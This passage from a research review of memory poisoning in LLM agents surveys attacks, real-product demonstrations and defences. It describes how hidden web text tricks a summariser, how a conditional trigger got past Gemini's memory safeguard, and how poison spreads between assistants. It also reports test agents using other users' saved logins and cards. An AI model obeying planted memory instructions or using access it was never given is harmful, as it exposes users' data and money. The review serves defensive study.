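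MINJA succeeded in 57% of tests on MIMIC-III and 90% on eICU, close to the rates Yang, Li and colleagues produced with honest users. The tasks and measures differ, so subtracting one rate from the other would be meaningless. But much of MINJA's success probably comes from the agent's tendency to copy old examples, with the attacker having the advantage of choosing the error.

### Another user's password

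Retrieving another user's information is not always harmful, so Liu and colleagues (2026) focused on logins in *Whose Credential Is It?*. They put 763 logins into one shared memory in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps with 99 users, and checked what an agent would retrieve for each of 414 tasks. In their main set-up, the results included another user's login for 84.7% of the apps a task required. Across 54 combinations of note style, query, search method and number of results, the figure ranged from 28.9% to 99.6%. Only giving each user a separate store eliminated these retrievals.

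The agents hardly ever used these logins. DeepSeek Flash used somebody else's login in none of 60 runs when the notes described earlier sessions, and in three of 60 when the notes presented the logins as facts about the current user. Claude Sonnet 5 never did so in 30 runs with the second kind of note.

Misuse became common when the memory lacked the current user's own login and presented a single login belonging to someone else as the user's. When the team reworded the retrieved notes as the user's own records, DeepSeek used another person's login in 8 of 60 runs when given five notes, but in 34 to 36 of 60 when given only the top note. Several conflicting logins may have been a clue that the records did not all belong to the user.

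In a stress test, So and colleagues deliberately created both conditions. They took an accurate memory of one user's logins and replaced one login with another user's working login. The heading above the logins said they all came from the first user's previous sessions. Seven models each attempted 35 tasks. Each model used the wrong login in 28 to 33 tasks and changed something in the other user's account in 4 to 15.

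AppWorld's official check passed 29 runs in which the agent used another person's access. In one of them, DeepSeek passed all nine tests after buying the requested earbuds with a stranger's saved card, even though a tag at the end of the memory entry named the card's owner.

#### Naming the owner

The team then compared two versions of a note about an earlier login, identical except that one named the person the agent had been working for. Seven models ran 35 tasks with each version, and two of those models ran another 30, making 305 pairs of runs. The agent misused the login in 92 runs when the note didn't name the person and in one run when it did.

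Four of the models accounted for 91 of the 92 cases. The other three almost never used the unnamed login either, so the test can't show whether naming the owner would help them. The team chose this as its main comparison only after collecting most of the data, which would normally call for caution. But in follow-up tests with designs fixed in advance, no model misused the login in the 720 runs where the sentence named its owner.

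Including the owner's name in a note seems to work because each task begins with the current user's name, which lets the agent notice a mismatch. When the team removed the current user's name from the start of the task, agents used the wrong login in 9 of 95 runs, even though the note named the owner. The effect was as strong when the usernames were phone numbers, so the agents were not just matching names to usernames. The position or form of the owner's name also mattered. A tag at the end of a record reduced Claude Sonnet 5's misuse only from 31 to 28 of 35 runs, while an owner field at the start reduced it to 3.

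A wrong name undid most of the benefit of naming owners. When every note named the current user as the owner, DeepSeek misused the login in 13 of 35 runs and Claude Sonnet 5 in 19. With the false name at the start of a record, the counts rose to 32 and 30, about the same as with no name. The system should therefore take the owner's identity from the authenticated session, not from anything the agent has read. On clean memory, each model completed three to five fewer tasks when the notes named owners.

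The false note about Holt's bank account resembles the stress test more than ordinary retrieval, because it may be the only account number in memory and it looks like the company's own information. Naming the note's source might help the agent notice the problem, but So and colleagues tested only personal logins, and a supplier's bank details do not belong to any one user.

### Spread through shared files

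Poison can spread between users who exchange files, even if their assistants have separate memories. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) studies assistants that each serve one person and have no direct contact with one another. An assistant reads a poisoned report and saves the attacker's goal, along with an instruction to pass it on. When its user later asks for an unrelated document, the assistant adds the poison to it. A colleague's assistant then reads that document and does the same.

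Assistants tend to shorten or reword the attack text when they save it, so it deteriorates at each step. The main version of the attack avoids this by using an outside service that the attacker runs. The saved instruction leads each assistant to send its new files to the service, which returns them with a fresh copy of the attack text. This version only works if assistants can send files to unfamiliar addresses. OpenClaw, the system in the experiment, allows this by default.

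The researchers simulated 36 workplaces and social groups, each with 3 to 12 people and one poisoned file, and ran each simulation twice per model. A hop is one step in the chain of infection. The assistant that reads the original file is hop 1, and an assistant that picks up the poison from the first assistant's document is hop 2.

| Model | Assistants that stored the goal | Runs reaching hop 1 | Runs reaching hop 2 | Runs reaching hop 4 |
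|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 80% | 57% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 78% | 67% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 99% | 92% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 100% | 93% | 76% |

If a chain has the same chance $p$ of continuing after each hop, the chance of reaching hop $h$ is:

$$S(h) = S(1)\,p^{\,h-1}$$

The estimated $p$ for DeepSeek-V4-Pro is 0.98, so about 94% of runs should reach hop 4 given enough time. Only 76% did, because most simulations ended while the poison was still spreading. For GPT-5.6 Luna, $p$ is 0.71, so about half of the surviving chains die out every two hops.

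Assistants that read a poisoned file usually stored the goal, from 69% of the time for GPT-5.6 Luna to 100% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But only 18–55% of the files that uninfected assistants read were poisoned, so the spread depended heavily on who exchanged files with whom. In larger simulations, with 30 assistants, three poisoned files and more time, the attack reached 60–80% of assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna and at least 90% of those running GPT-OSS-120B or DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Some chains of infection reached hop 8.

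The most active fifth of the infected assistants caused 69% of the transmissions, while more than half infected no others. In one run, a single document directly infected 14 assistants over 41 time steps, and these infected eight more.

Between 96% and 100% of the infected assistants also sent files to the attacker's service. The experiment favoured the attacker because every assistant in a simulation used the same model, the researchers had tuned the attack to that model, and nothing screened the files or the memories. Tuning took a lot of work for some models. GPT-5.6 Luna required 4,002 development runs, and the team stopped work on Grok 4.6 after 571 because of the cost, when about a fifth of the attacks were reaching a second assistant.

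Blocking uploads to unknown addresses would disable the outside service and leave the attacker with the version that deteriorates. Clearing an infected assistant's memory would do much less, because the assistant could pick up the same instructions the next time its user opened one of the poisoned documents still in circulation.

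## Memory poisoning in deployed assistants

Companies are already trying to poison the memories of assistants that people use every day, and researchers have shown on real products that such attacks can work. But there is no confirmed case of a user losing something because their assistant saved a planted entry and gave worse advice as a result.

### The "Summarize with AI" button

In February 2026, Microsoft described a marketing technique that it calls AI recommendation poisoning. Many websites have a button, often labelled "Summarize with AI", that opens the visitor's AI assistant. The button is a link, and most major assistants let a link include a pre-written prompt. An legitimate prompt only requests a summary of the page, but those Microsoft investigated also included instructions to remember the company as a trusted source or to favour it in future conversations.

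The visitor gets the summary and may never notice the other request, although hovering over the button shows the full link. If the assistant follows that request, it saves an entry that looks like the visitor's own preference.

Unlike most indirect prompt injections, this text arrives as the user's own message, so telling the model to distrust web pages doesn't help. The forged browser requests that Xing and colleagues used in 2013 worked for much the same reason.

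Microsoft reviewed AI-related links in email traffic for 60 days and found more than 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health, legal services and recipe sites. Some reports confuse the number of prompts with the number of companies. For example, OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks*, an AI-generated entry in an incident database, puts the number of companies at over 50. It also classifies the harm as having happened because Microsoft had tracked real attempts, but attempts alone don't show that harm occurred.

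All the companies were real businesses, and Microsoft found no hackers or scammers among them. One sold security software. In most of the published examples, the company only tried to get the assistant to treat it as a trusted source, but the most aggressive prompts added advertising copy to the assistant's memory, including product features. Several prompts promoted health or financial sites, where biased advice could do the most damage.

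Microsoft traced the practice to freely available tools, including CiteMET, a package of ready-made code for adding the buttons to a website. Sellers advertise these tools as a way to build a "presence in AI memory". The use of such tools probably explains why similar wording turned up in unrelated industries.

This is good evidence that the practice exists and has spread well beyond one trade, but much weaker evidence of how common it is. Microsoft doesn't report how many links it reviewed, and a sample of email misses any button whose link nobody emailed. The search queries Microsoft published for other security teams look for words such as "remember" and "trusted", so a similar search would miss requests that use different words.

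The investigation counted prompts, so it also doesn't show how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the entry, or how many later answers changed. Microsoft says only that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. Its examples of harm, such as a finance chief who commits millions to a supplier on a poisoned assistant's advice, are hypothetical.

### Demonstrations on real products

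The security researcher Johann Rehberger told OpenAI in May 2024 that a web page could make ChatGPT save false memories. As Rehberger recounts in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, OpenAI closed the report, calling it a model safety issue, not a security concern. A month later, Rehberger demonstrated a more serious version on the Mac app. The planted memory made ChatGPT load an invisible image from an outside server in every later chat, with the user's messages written into the image's address. In September 2024 OpenAI blocked this way of sending data out, but web pages could still write to memory.

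Google had a safeguard that generally stopped Gemini from saving memories while it processed untrusted material. Rehberger got around it in Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* (2025). He put an instruction in a document for Gemini to save false facts if the user's next reply was a common word such as "yes", and Gemini then treated that reply as permission. MPBench's conditional commands work the same way. Google judged the attack's likelihood and impact to be low, with some reason, since the victim has to open the document and keep chatting, and Gemini shows a notice when it saves a memory.

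Google's response to a related data-theft attack resembled OpenAI's. According to Techzine, Google restricted Gemini's ability to display links and did not fix the underlying problem, since there was no known way left to get the data out. This approach makes sense if the main worry is theft, but it does not prevent biased recommendations, which reach the user through the assistant's ordinary answers.

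#### Unit 42's travel assistant

The most detailed demonstration is *When AI Remembers Too Much*, published in October 2025 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The team built a travel assistant with Amazon's Bedrock Agents service. When a session ends, a language model summarises it and saves the summary to the assistant's memory for that user, where it can stay for up to a year. The model's input also includes the text of any web page the assistant opened, which gave the attacker a way to influence the summary.

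1. The attacker persuades a user to give the assistant a link to a guide to national parks. The page contains text that human readers cannot see.
2. The assistant reads the page and answers normally. The hidden text has no effect yet because it targets the summariser.
3. The session ends. The hidden text imitates the markers that show the summariser where the conversation starts and stops, so the summariser mistakes part of the page for its own instructions. It copies the attacker's command into memory under an invented heading.
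4. The user returns several days later to book a trip. Bedrock places the saved summary among the assistant's system instructions, which strongly influence what a model does.
5. The assistant books the trip and also sends the booking details to the attacker's server, with no sign of this in the chat.

Unit 42 used Bedrock's default templates but left off Guardrails, Amazon's optional filter. Amazon replied that turning on the filter's policy against prompt attacks provides effective protection. Unit 42 agrees that Bedrock's built-in protections can stop this attack, and it doesn't consider the attack a flaw in Bedrock, since any agent that mixes web text with instructions faces the same problem. Unit 42 didn't report a success rate. The demonstration shows that the attack is possible on a lightly protected agent, but customers can't use it to estimate the risk to a well-protected one.

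Nassi, Cohen and Yair attacked Gemini-powered assistants through emails, calendar invitations and shared documents, and permanent memory poisoning was one of their five classes of attack. Antipov (2026) reports in *Один имейл — и ИИ-помощник уже врёт вам* that an attack called MEMGHOST plants false memories in OpenClaw with a single email. Even a model trained to ignore outside instructions saved the false information in 49% of cases.

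### Instructions planted in web pages

An assistant can also pick up a company's instructions from a page without anyone clicking a button. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) reports 15,387 confirmed cases of text written to give AI systems orders, found by searching 1.2 billion web addresses and two databases of internet-connected servers. Of these, 1,521 cases on 139 sites, about a tenth of the total, were attempts to manipulate reputations. They included 1,040 that promoted content or products, 502 that demanded positive reviews and 48 that promoted job candidates, with some cases in more than one group.

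These totals can mislead. Another 542 cases contained text instructing AI systems to cite the page as a source, but nearly all were copies of one text on a single site. The search also relied on known phrases, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions, so it could easily have missed a polite request to remember a company or a false statement with no instruction.

The instructions rarely worked in 5,200 trials with 13 models. The highest success rate was 8%, with smaller models reading plain text. When the models received the page with its structure intact, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. The trials tested summarization without memory, so they can't show whether an instruction that failed to change a summary might still have been saved in an agent's notes.

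Google ran a similar search in 2026 and also found mostly crude attempts, many of them pranks or experiments. Some pages asked assistants to promote a business over its competitors, and at least one of these prompts seemed to come from automated marketing software. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, apparently from a low level. Google saw little use of the advanced data-theft attacks that researchers had published in 2025, which suggests that these attacks had not quickly become common on the open web. The search left out most social media.

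### Confirmed harm up to November 2026

None of these investigations or demonstrations identifies a person or company that lost money because of a poisoned memory. Warnings continued through 2026, often based on research or invented examples. In July, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) covered four attacks on agents, all by research teams, one of which involved poisoned memory. In November, *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026) cited a warning from Forcepoint, a security company. Forcepoint's example is an imagined traveller whose assistant recommends a fake support service after a cancelled flight.

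Many of these warnings come from companies that sell protection, which is a reason for some caution. But the lack of known victims is weak evidence that there are none. Someone who buys mediocre software on an assistant's advice has no reason to suspect the assistant, and may never have looked at its saved memories. The companies that run assistants are much better placed to find out whether users have been affected, and their data would be more useful than another demonstration. They could count the accounts that gained an entry praising a company soon after the user followed one of its links, then check whether those users received different recommendations.

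Microsoft says that Copilot now filters known attacks, separates users' instructions from outside content, and lets users see and delete saved memories. In several cases, the company's researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported. Still, in manual tests in 2026, Pulipaka and colleagues got ChatGPT and Claude to save nearly all the false memories they tried, though they used documents rather than buttons.

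The buttons are still in use. Reflectiz's *AI Recommendation Poisoning*, written after Microsoft's investigation, describes one on the blog of a company that sells software for managing user consent, and others on pages where a web security software company compares itself with its competitors. A customer who clicked one of these for a neutral second opinion would have asked the assistant to trust the seller on security from then on. Reflectiz, which sells a tool for finding such links, found the requests in the pages' code but doesn't report testing whether any assistant saved them.

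### Compared with paid reviews and search manipulation

Like the Amazon sellers who refunded reviewers, companies that add these buttons want customers to see praise without knowing that the seller arranged it. Microsoft compares the technique to manipulating search rankings and to adware, software that keeps showing advertisements on a person's computer without proper consent.

In a third trade, which falls between paid reviews and memory buttons, agencies plant material on the web for assistants to find. 北京青年报's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), an investigation by a Beijing newspaper, describes Chinese agencies that invent product tests and experts for this purpose. One assistant consequently recommended a nonexistent smart wristband. The agencies ask the assistant about a product before and after their campaign, and consider the job basically done when the client's brand appears in the answer.

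| | Paid reviews | Planted web content | Memory buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the company | About $19 per review in He and colleagues' example | Writing and placing articles, or an agency's fee | Almost nothing with a free tool |
| Who sees the effect | Anyone who looks at the product | Anyone whose assistant finds the content | Only people who click |
| How the company checks the result | Ratings and sales | By asking the assistant | It can count clicks but can't see users' memories |

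The last row could matter a good deal. An Amazon seller can tell whether fake reviews pay for themselves and will presumably stop using them if they don't. A company can't see whether its memory button works, but the button costs so little that there is little reason to remove it. The number of companies using memory buttons is therefore a poor guide to how well they work.

The customers may be similar too. According to the Beijing investigation, the agencies' clients include many small and new brands, along with sellers of health products and cosmetics, which have high profit margins. On Amazon, fake reviews mostly suited lesser-known brands and high-margin goods. Microsoft doesn't describe the size or margins of the 31 companies in its report, so it isn't clear whether they fit this pattern.

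Enforcement has begun with public answers. Southern (2026) reports in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* that by June 2026, Google's spam policies covered attempts to manipulate the AI answers in its search engine. A search company can inspect the pages and answers involved, but it cannot see an entry in one person's ChatGPT memory.

### Private memories and shared stores

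When each user has a separate memory, a click on a memory button affects only the person who clicked. Suppose 10,000 people read a blog post, 1% click the button, and the assistant saves the entry for half of them. If a fifth of those 50 people later ask a question that the entry affects, the company gets ten biased answers. Now suppose a single reader clicks while using a workplace assistant with one memory shared by 500 employees, and the assistant saves the entry. If a fifth of them ask such a question, that one click produces 100 biased answers, and 499 of the people exposed never visited the page.

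These numbers are invented, and they leave out some advantages of sharing. A colleague might notice the entry, and deleting it would protect everyone at once, whereas 50 private entries need 50 separate deletions. Genuine notes from other staff might also compete with it. But a user who finds a strange preference in a private memory knows it isn't theirs, while people who find one in a shared store may leave it alone because they assume a colleague wanted it there.

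None of the cases above involved a live attack on a shared agent memory. The prompts Microsoft described targeted the assistant of whoever clicked, Rehberger attacked individual accounts, and Unit 42 gave each user a separate memory so that an attack would affect only one person. The evidence on shared memory still comes from experiments such as MINJA.

The closest equivalent to a shared memory in real use is the web, which many assistants search for all their users. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that a coordinated group on Reddit got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state, falsely, that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Southern's *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools often cite. Four tools cited it within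 a week, but most of the other topics the researchers tried failed. The invented concept may have succeeded because it had no genuine pages to compete with, just as films with few ratings were often the easiest to promote.

Web content stays public, so anyone can find a false post and dispute or report it. But once an agent has copied the claim into a company's private store, outsiders cannot see the copy, and correcting the original page does not correct it. Attacks of this kind could already be happening without appearing in any of the data described here. Microsoft searched email for links to well-known assistants, and the web surveys searched public pages, so neither would detect a false note in a company's shared memory.

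## Tests of anomaly detection and filtering

The company that runs an agent can inspect the agent's private memory store, which outsiders can't see, and everything that goes in or comes out. Several research groups have built software that uses this access to look for poisoning. Their results range from almost complete protection to none, depending on the model, the type of memory and how the attacker words the text.

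### Where a check can run

A check before an entry is written to memory can keep it out altogether. The page or email the entry came from is still available at that point, but the tasks it will affect are not yet known. While entries are stored, software can rescan them, lower the trust placed in them as they age, or delete them. A check at retrieval can examine an entry alongside the user's request, but it has to run on every request, which takes time and money.

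Some memory entries look harmless when checked without the request they are applied to. *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a note telling an agent to put urgent-looking emails first, which seems sensible until one of them is a phishing email. The paper also cites a benchmark in which language-model detectors missed 66% of poisoned entries.

### Scoring an entry before saving it

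*When Agents Remember Too Much* tests filters on 16 attacks sent by email or calendar invitation. Each attack has one version that gives orders and another that states false facts or makes polite requests. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to look for prompt injection, it caught 85% of the versions that gave orders but only 6% of the others. A model trained specifically to detect prompt injection caught no attacks of either kind.

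The paper proposes a filter called AM-Sentry, in which a language model scores each candidate entry. The middle of its three settings combines the scores in two formulas:

$$U = 0.6u + 0.4r \qquad V = t\,(1 - o)$$

Here $u$ is how useful the entry looks for future tasks and $r$ is how reliable it seems. The type score, $t$, is 1 for an instruction, 0.7 for a workflow, 0.1 for contact information and 0 for a fact. The origin score, $o$, is 1 for something the user said and 0.2 for an untrusted email. The system saves the entry if $U$ is above 0.4 and $V$ is below 0.6.

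Suppose the false Holt account number arrives in an untrusted email. The model rates it essential ($u = 1$), unreliable ($r = 0$) and a piece of contact information ($t = 0.1$). Then $U$ is 0.6 and $V$ is 0.08, so the system saves it. A plain fact always has a $V$ of 0, whatever its source, and if it is also rated essential, the system saves it however low its reliability score. Even a false workflow from an untrusted email gets a $V$ of 0.56, which is still low enough to pass.

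AM-Sentry's strictest setting gives each entry seven scores, including one for whether it could change the agent's behaviour. A second model call then checks for signs that the text manipulated the first. With ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini, this setting let in about 15% of the gentler attacks on average. With Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, it let in 77%. Adding a check at retrieval reduced the share of attacks that changed the agent's behaviour to below 12% for the larger models and to 20% for Llama. The loss of usefulness was small. However, the attacks were not designed to get past AM-Sentry, so these rates are probably the best case.

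*Before It Persists* describes another kind of check, which stores a new observation as evidence and promotes it to a belief only when it has enough independent support and conflicts with nothing. This fits the Holt case better because it doesn't require a model to guess from the wording whether an account number is false. But independence is hard to recognise, since five employees' sessions may all have drawn on the same page.

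### Harm that a summary hides

Many agents store summaries, so designers have to decide whether to check the original text or the summary. In *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in simulated online discussions between agents. They ran each discussion twice, once with a hostile first reply and once with a constructive one. The later agents had the same neutral instructions both times. Each read the message it was answering and a running summary of the discussion.

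An automated detector scored every text for toxicity from 0 to 1 and treated anything below 0.5 as safe. Across 200 pairs of discussions run with GPT-4o-mini, every summary passed, and the summaries of hostile discussions averaged 0.085. But the messages that agents wrote after reading those summaries averaged 0.141, compared with 0.001 in the constructive versions. Wang and colleagues call the difference, 0.140, the sub-threshold propagation gap.

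Summarising removes the insults that the detector recognises but keeps the conflict. For example, a summary might read, "The discussion has become heated, and the participants strongly disagree." This sentence contains no toxic language, but it can still lead the next agent to write a hostile reply.

| What the system cleaned | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.140 |
| The finished summary, by blocking | 0.103 |
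| The finished summary, by rewriting | 0.086 |
| Messages before summarising, by rewriting | 0.0006 |
| Messages before summarising, by removing toxic text | 0.0004 |

Cleaning the messages before summarizing them worked far better because the detector could still find the insults. The order may not explain the whole difference, since early cleaning also removed hostile text that later agents could otherwise read directly in the conversation. When agents saw the summary but no earlier messages, the gap without any cleaning was 0.097, so the summary carries a good deal of the influence by itself.

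The results with Llama 3.1 8B were less clear. The gap was only 0.015 before any defence. Controls on the conversation reduced it to 0.005, controls on memory to 0.003, and both together to 0.001. The uncertainty in these figures is too large for their order to mean much.

A false account number contains no toxic words, so this detector would miss it at either stage. The order of the stages still seems to matter, because a summary such as the note about Holt can omit the page that the account number came from.

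### Trust scores and ageing

Sunil and colleagues, who replicated MINJA and showed how genuine entries can protect a medical agent, also tested a defence based on trust scores. Their system scores each candidate entry from 0 to 1, lowering the score if the agent's code looks dangerous, the answer seems irrelevant or wrong, or the text resembles a known attack, such as an instruction to use one patient's record in place of another's. It stores only high-scoring entries in memory. At retrieval, it lowers the scores of older entries and ignores any below a threshold.

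The team sent the agent 101 poisoned requests. They tested two models, each serving as both the agent and its guard, and the two failed in opposite ways.

With GPT-4o-mini, 23 candidate entries reached the memory check, and the system rejected all of them. The highest score was 0.4. This kept poisoned entries out but left the agent with an empty memory, so it gave no more protection than turning memory off.

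With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the system rejected 69 of 151 candidates and gave the other 82 a perfect score of 1.0. Of these, 54 were poisoned and 28 were genuine, so about two-thirds of the agent's "trusted" memory came from the attacker. All 54 contained a keyword that the system's first filter was supposed to look for, which suggests that part of the problem was how the system combined its checks. The system could also compare the agent's answers with the dataset's correct ones, an advantage few real systems would have.

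The retrieval check would have removed none of the 54, since it relied on the same mistaken scores. Reducing trust with age would also have acted too late. Suppose trust halves every 90 days and the threshold is 0.5. A poisoned entry that starts at 1.0 then remains usable for 90 days, but the false payment in the Holt example happens after three weeks. The trust score of the company's genuine record of Holt's account, saved a year earlier, would have fallen to about 0.06, and the record would have dropped out of the results. Ageing is reasonable for information that goes stale, but it gives more trust to the newest entries, which may be the attacker's.

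#### Trusted agents that turn bad

*SuperLocalMemory* (Bhardwaj, 2026) assigns trust scores to the agents that write to memory rather than to the entries themselves. An agent whose score falls below 0.3 can no longer write or delete. One test simulated a camouflage attack, in which an agent behaves normally for 100 operations and then starts writing entries that contradict existing memory. The attacker's score fell from 0.902 to 0.249 by the end of the test, below the blocking threshold. Honest agents' scores converged on about 0.945, and the system blocked none of them.

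This shows that the score can eventually catch a contributor who turns bad. For a shared memory, it matters more how much poison gets in first, which the paper doesn't report. A rough estimate is possible from one of its formulas for updating trust:

$$t_{\text{new}} = t_{\text{old}} + \frac{\delta}{1 + 0.01n}$$

Here, $n$ is the number of signals the system has already recorded about the agent. The change $\delta$ is −0.02 for a contradictory write, +0.01 for a consistent one and +0.015 for a retrieval that proves correct. After 100 signals, one contradictory write therefore lowers an agent's score by only 0.01. An agent starting from 0.902 could make about 70 such writes before reaching 0.3. The simulation used a different, Bayesian score, so the number there may differ, but under both methods a good history reduces the effect of later offences.

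A patient attacker could do better by continuing to behave well. One consistent write and one correct retrieval together raise trust by 0.025, which more than offsets a contradictory write. By these figures, an agent could poison memory with every third operation without a net loss of trust.

Bhardwaj's test also makes the attack easy to recognise, because every bad write contradicts something. The first note about Holt's account would be harder to detect because it has no such conflict. The company's own purchasing assistant, which has an excellent record, wrote it after reading a bad page. A writer's record is a poor guide to whether a note is true when the writer is copying from strangers.

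### Comparing memories with one another

Instead of judging entries one at a time, A-MemGuard looks for a retrieved memory that leads to a different conclusion from the rest:

1. The agent retrieves several memories related to the request.
2. For each memory separately, the model explains how it would use that memory to handle the request. The system reduces the explanation to a short chain of steps.
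3. The system measures how far each chain differs from the others and drops any memory whose difference exceeds a threshold.
4. It saves the rejected reasoning as a "lesson". If the agent's final plan resembles a stored lesson, the agent has to revise the plan.

If four notes lead the purchasing assistant to one Holt account and a fifth leads it to another, the fifth is the outlier. Wei and colleagues report that A-MemGuard cut attack success by more than 95%, and by more than 97% on a medical agent. They report a reduction of more than 60% for indirect attacks in which the agent's own errors become precedents for new ones.

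These results depend on poisoned entries being a small minority. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) describes an attack that floods the store with consistent forged entries until they become the consensus, and finds that A-MemGuard fails against it. If the search returns eight notes and the attacker wrote five, the three genuine ones look anomalous. A-MemGuard might then save the correct reasoning as a mistake to avoid.

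The comparison can also fail when there are too few relevant memories. A single memory can't be compared with anything, so *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark that adapts A-MemGuard to its own memory design, skips the comparison when only one record is available. Having five notes may not help if one gives Holt's account and the others are about delivery times and cardboard. *When Agents Remember Too Much* considers the method unsuitable for memories made of facts, because they don't produce lines of reasoning that the system can compare.

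A-MemGuard therefore suits an agent with many comparable examples of past work and few poisoned ones. In such an agent, genuine examples already crowd out much of the poison.

### Results on Trojan Hippo

To compare defences fairly, researchers need to test them against the same attacks and measure which normal functions each one breaks. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) uses an email assistant as its test case. The attacker sends one email, and the assistant stores a hidden instruction from it. Nothing happens until the user mentions a sensitive subject, such as tax or health, perhaps 100 sessions later. The assistant then forwards the user's message to the attacker.

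An automated search generates the attack emails over up to 40 rounds. In each round, a language model proposes eight variations, the system tests them on a copy of the assistant, and the best ones become the starting point for the next round. The benchmark then measures success on cases not used in the search. Without a defence, the attack succeeded against Gemini 3.1 Pro in 80–100% of trials, depending on the type of memory.

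The benchmark includes four simple defences:

- The assistant stores only the user's own messages.
- The assistant stores nothing from a session in which it has read email.
- The system limits each stored entry to 80 characters, so that long instructions lose their ending or split into pieces.
- The system blocks outgoing email in any session in which the assistant has read its inbox or retrieved a memory that came from it.

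The length limit is the only defense that is meant to make poison harmless while leaving the assistant's abilities mostly intact. It was also the weakest, because the search for attacks found shorter ones. On Gemini, it reduced the attack success rate from 85% to 30% when the assistant searched past conversations, but the rate stayed at 85% when the assistant kept an explicit list of facts.

Jiang and colleagues later tried these defences with seven other models. They added their own versions of A-MemGuard and of a language-model auditor, which checks each retrieved record separately and discards suspicious ones. The table shows results for memory that searches past conversations. The first number in each cell is the attack success rate, the share of cases in which the assistant sent the user's information to the attacker. The second is a usefulness score out of 100.

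| Model | No defence | 80-character limit | A-MemGuard | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% / 82 | 0% / 71 | 0% / 34 | 0% / 53 |
| GLM-5 | 10% / 67 | 20% / 66 | 15% / 69 | 5% / 64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20% / 99 | 30% / 82 | 25% / 83 | 0% / 91 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% / 99 | 0% / 87 | 0% / 95 | 0% / 99 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 80% / 54 | 10% / 44 | 70% / 51 | 0% / 55 |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 35% / 90 | 10% / 86 | 10% / 96 | 0% / 96 |
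| Gemma-4-31B | 60% / 98 | 20% / 87 | 55% / 96 | 0% / 93 |

The usefulness score is the harmonic mean of success on seven kinds of task, so it drops sharply if a defence ruins even one. An assistant that scores 90 on six kinds and 10 on the seventh has an ordinary average of 79 but a harmonic mean of 42.

On Kimi, A-MemGuard reduced attack success only from 80% to 70% and slightly reduced usefulness. On Claude, the attack never worked even without the defense, but A-MemGuard cut usefulness from 82 to 34. It clearly helped only on Qwen. Each percentage comes from 20 cases, so Kimi's drop represents two cases, and the apparent increases on GLM-5 and GPT-5.4 may be chance. But a 95% reduction would have brought Kimi's rate down to about 4%. Jiang and colleagues reimplemented the method, and pieces of old email conversations may give it little to compare, so these results are stronger evidence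 against relying on A-MemGuard everywhere than against the original results.

The auditor did much better, with at most one successful attack in 20 on any model. The test probably overstates its effectiveness for two reasons. Jiang and colleagues reused attacks prepared for the undefended assistant, so the search could not adapt to the auditor. An instruction to forward private messages to a stranger also stands out in memory. ChatGPT's fall from 85% to 6% on politely worded attacks suggests that an auditor might do far worse with a plain false statement.

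Auditors also differ in what they receive and return. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) uses one that receives the whole set of retrieved memories and returns a cleaned version. This auditor could in principle detect two notes that are dangerous only together, such as the note about Holt's Leeds office and the note with that office's account number.

The type of memory affected the attack's success as much as the defence did. With no defence, the attack succeeded against Kimi in 80% of cases when the assistant searched old conversations or kept them in its context, but never when it kept an explicit list or used Mem0, which extracts separate facts. Against GLM-5 with Mem0, the attack succeeded in 15% of cases with no defence, 15% with A-MemGuard and 5% with the auditor.

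The three defences that restrict the assistant's abilities kept attack success to 5% or less in the searched conversations, but greatly reduced the assistant's usefulness. Storing nothing after reading email and blocking outgoing email each gave every model a usefulness score of zero, because at least one kind of task became impossible. Storing only the user's messages gave scores between 0 and 66.

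Even the rule on outgoing email failed in 10% of GLM-5's cases with two other types of memory. Jiang and colleagues traced the failures to a bug. When the assistant searched its inbox, one part of the software marked the session as untrusted, but the part that blocks outgoing email never received the update. The rule itself was sound, so an operator who tested only the rule would have missed the problem.

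### Why most alerts are false

Poisoned entries are probably rare in a normal memory store. As with fake profiles on a large ratings site, this makes even an accurate detector hard to use. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 writes and 10 of them are poisoned. A detector catches 95% of poisoned entries and wrongly flags 2% of genuine ones. All these numbers are invented. The expected results are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
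|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Genuine | 199.8 | 9,790.2 | 9,990 |
| Total | 209.3 | 9,790.7 | 10,000 |

Only 9.5 of about 209 alerts, or 4.5%, are correct. The detector flags only 2% of genuine entries, but there are 999 genuine entries for every poisoned one, so false alerts outnumber correct ones by about 21 to 1.

Even a detector that found all 10 poisoned entries would be right in fewer than 5% of its alerts. Reducing false alarms would help far more. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, about half of the alerts would be correct. Running a second detector on the flagged entries could raise the share of correct alerts to 69%, but only if its errors were unrelated to the first detector's, which is unlikely if the two detectors are prompts to the same language model.

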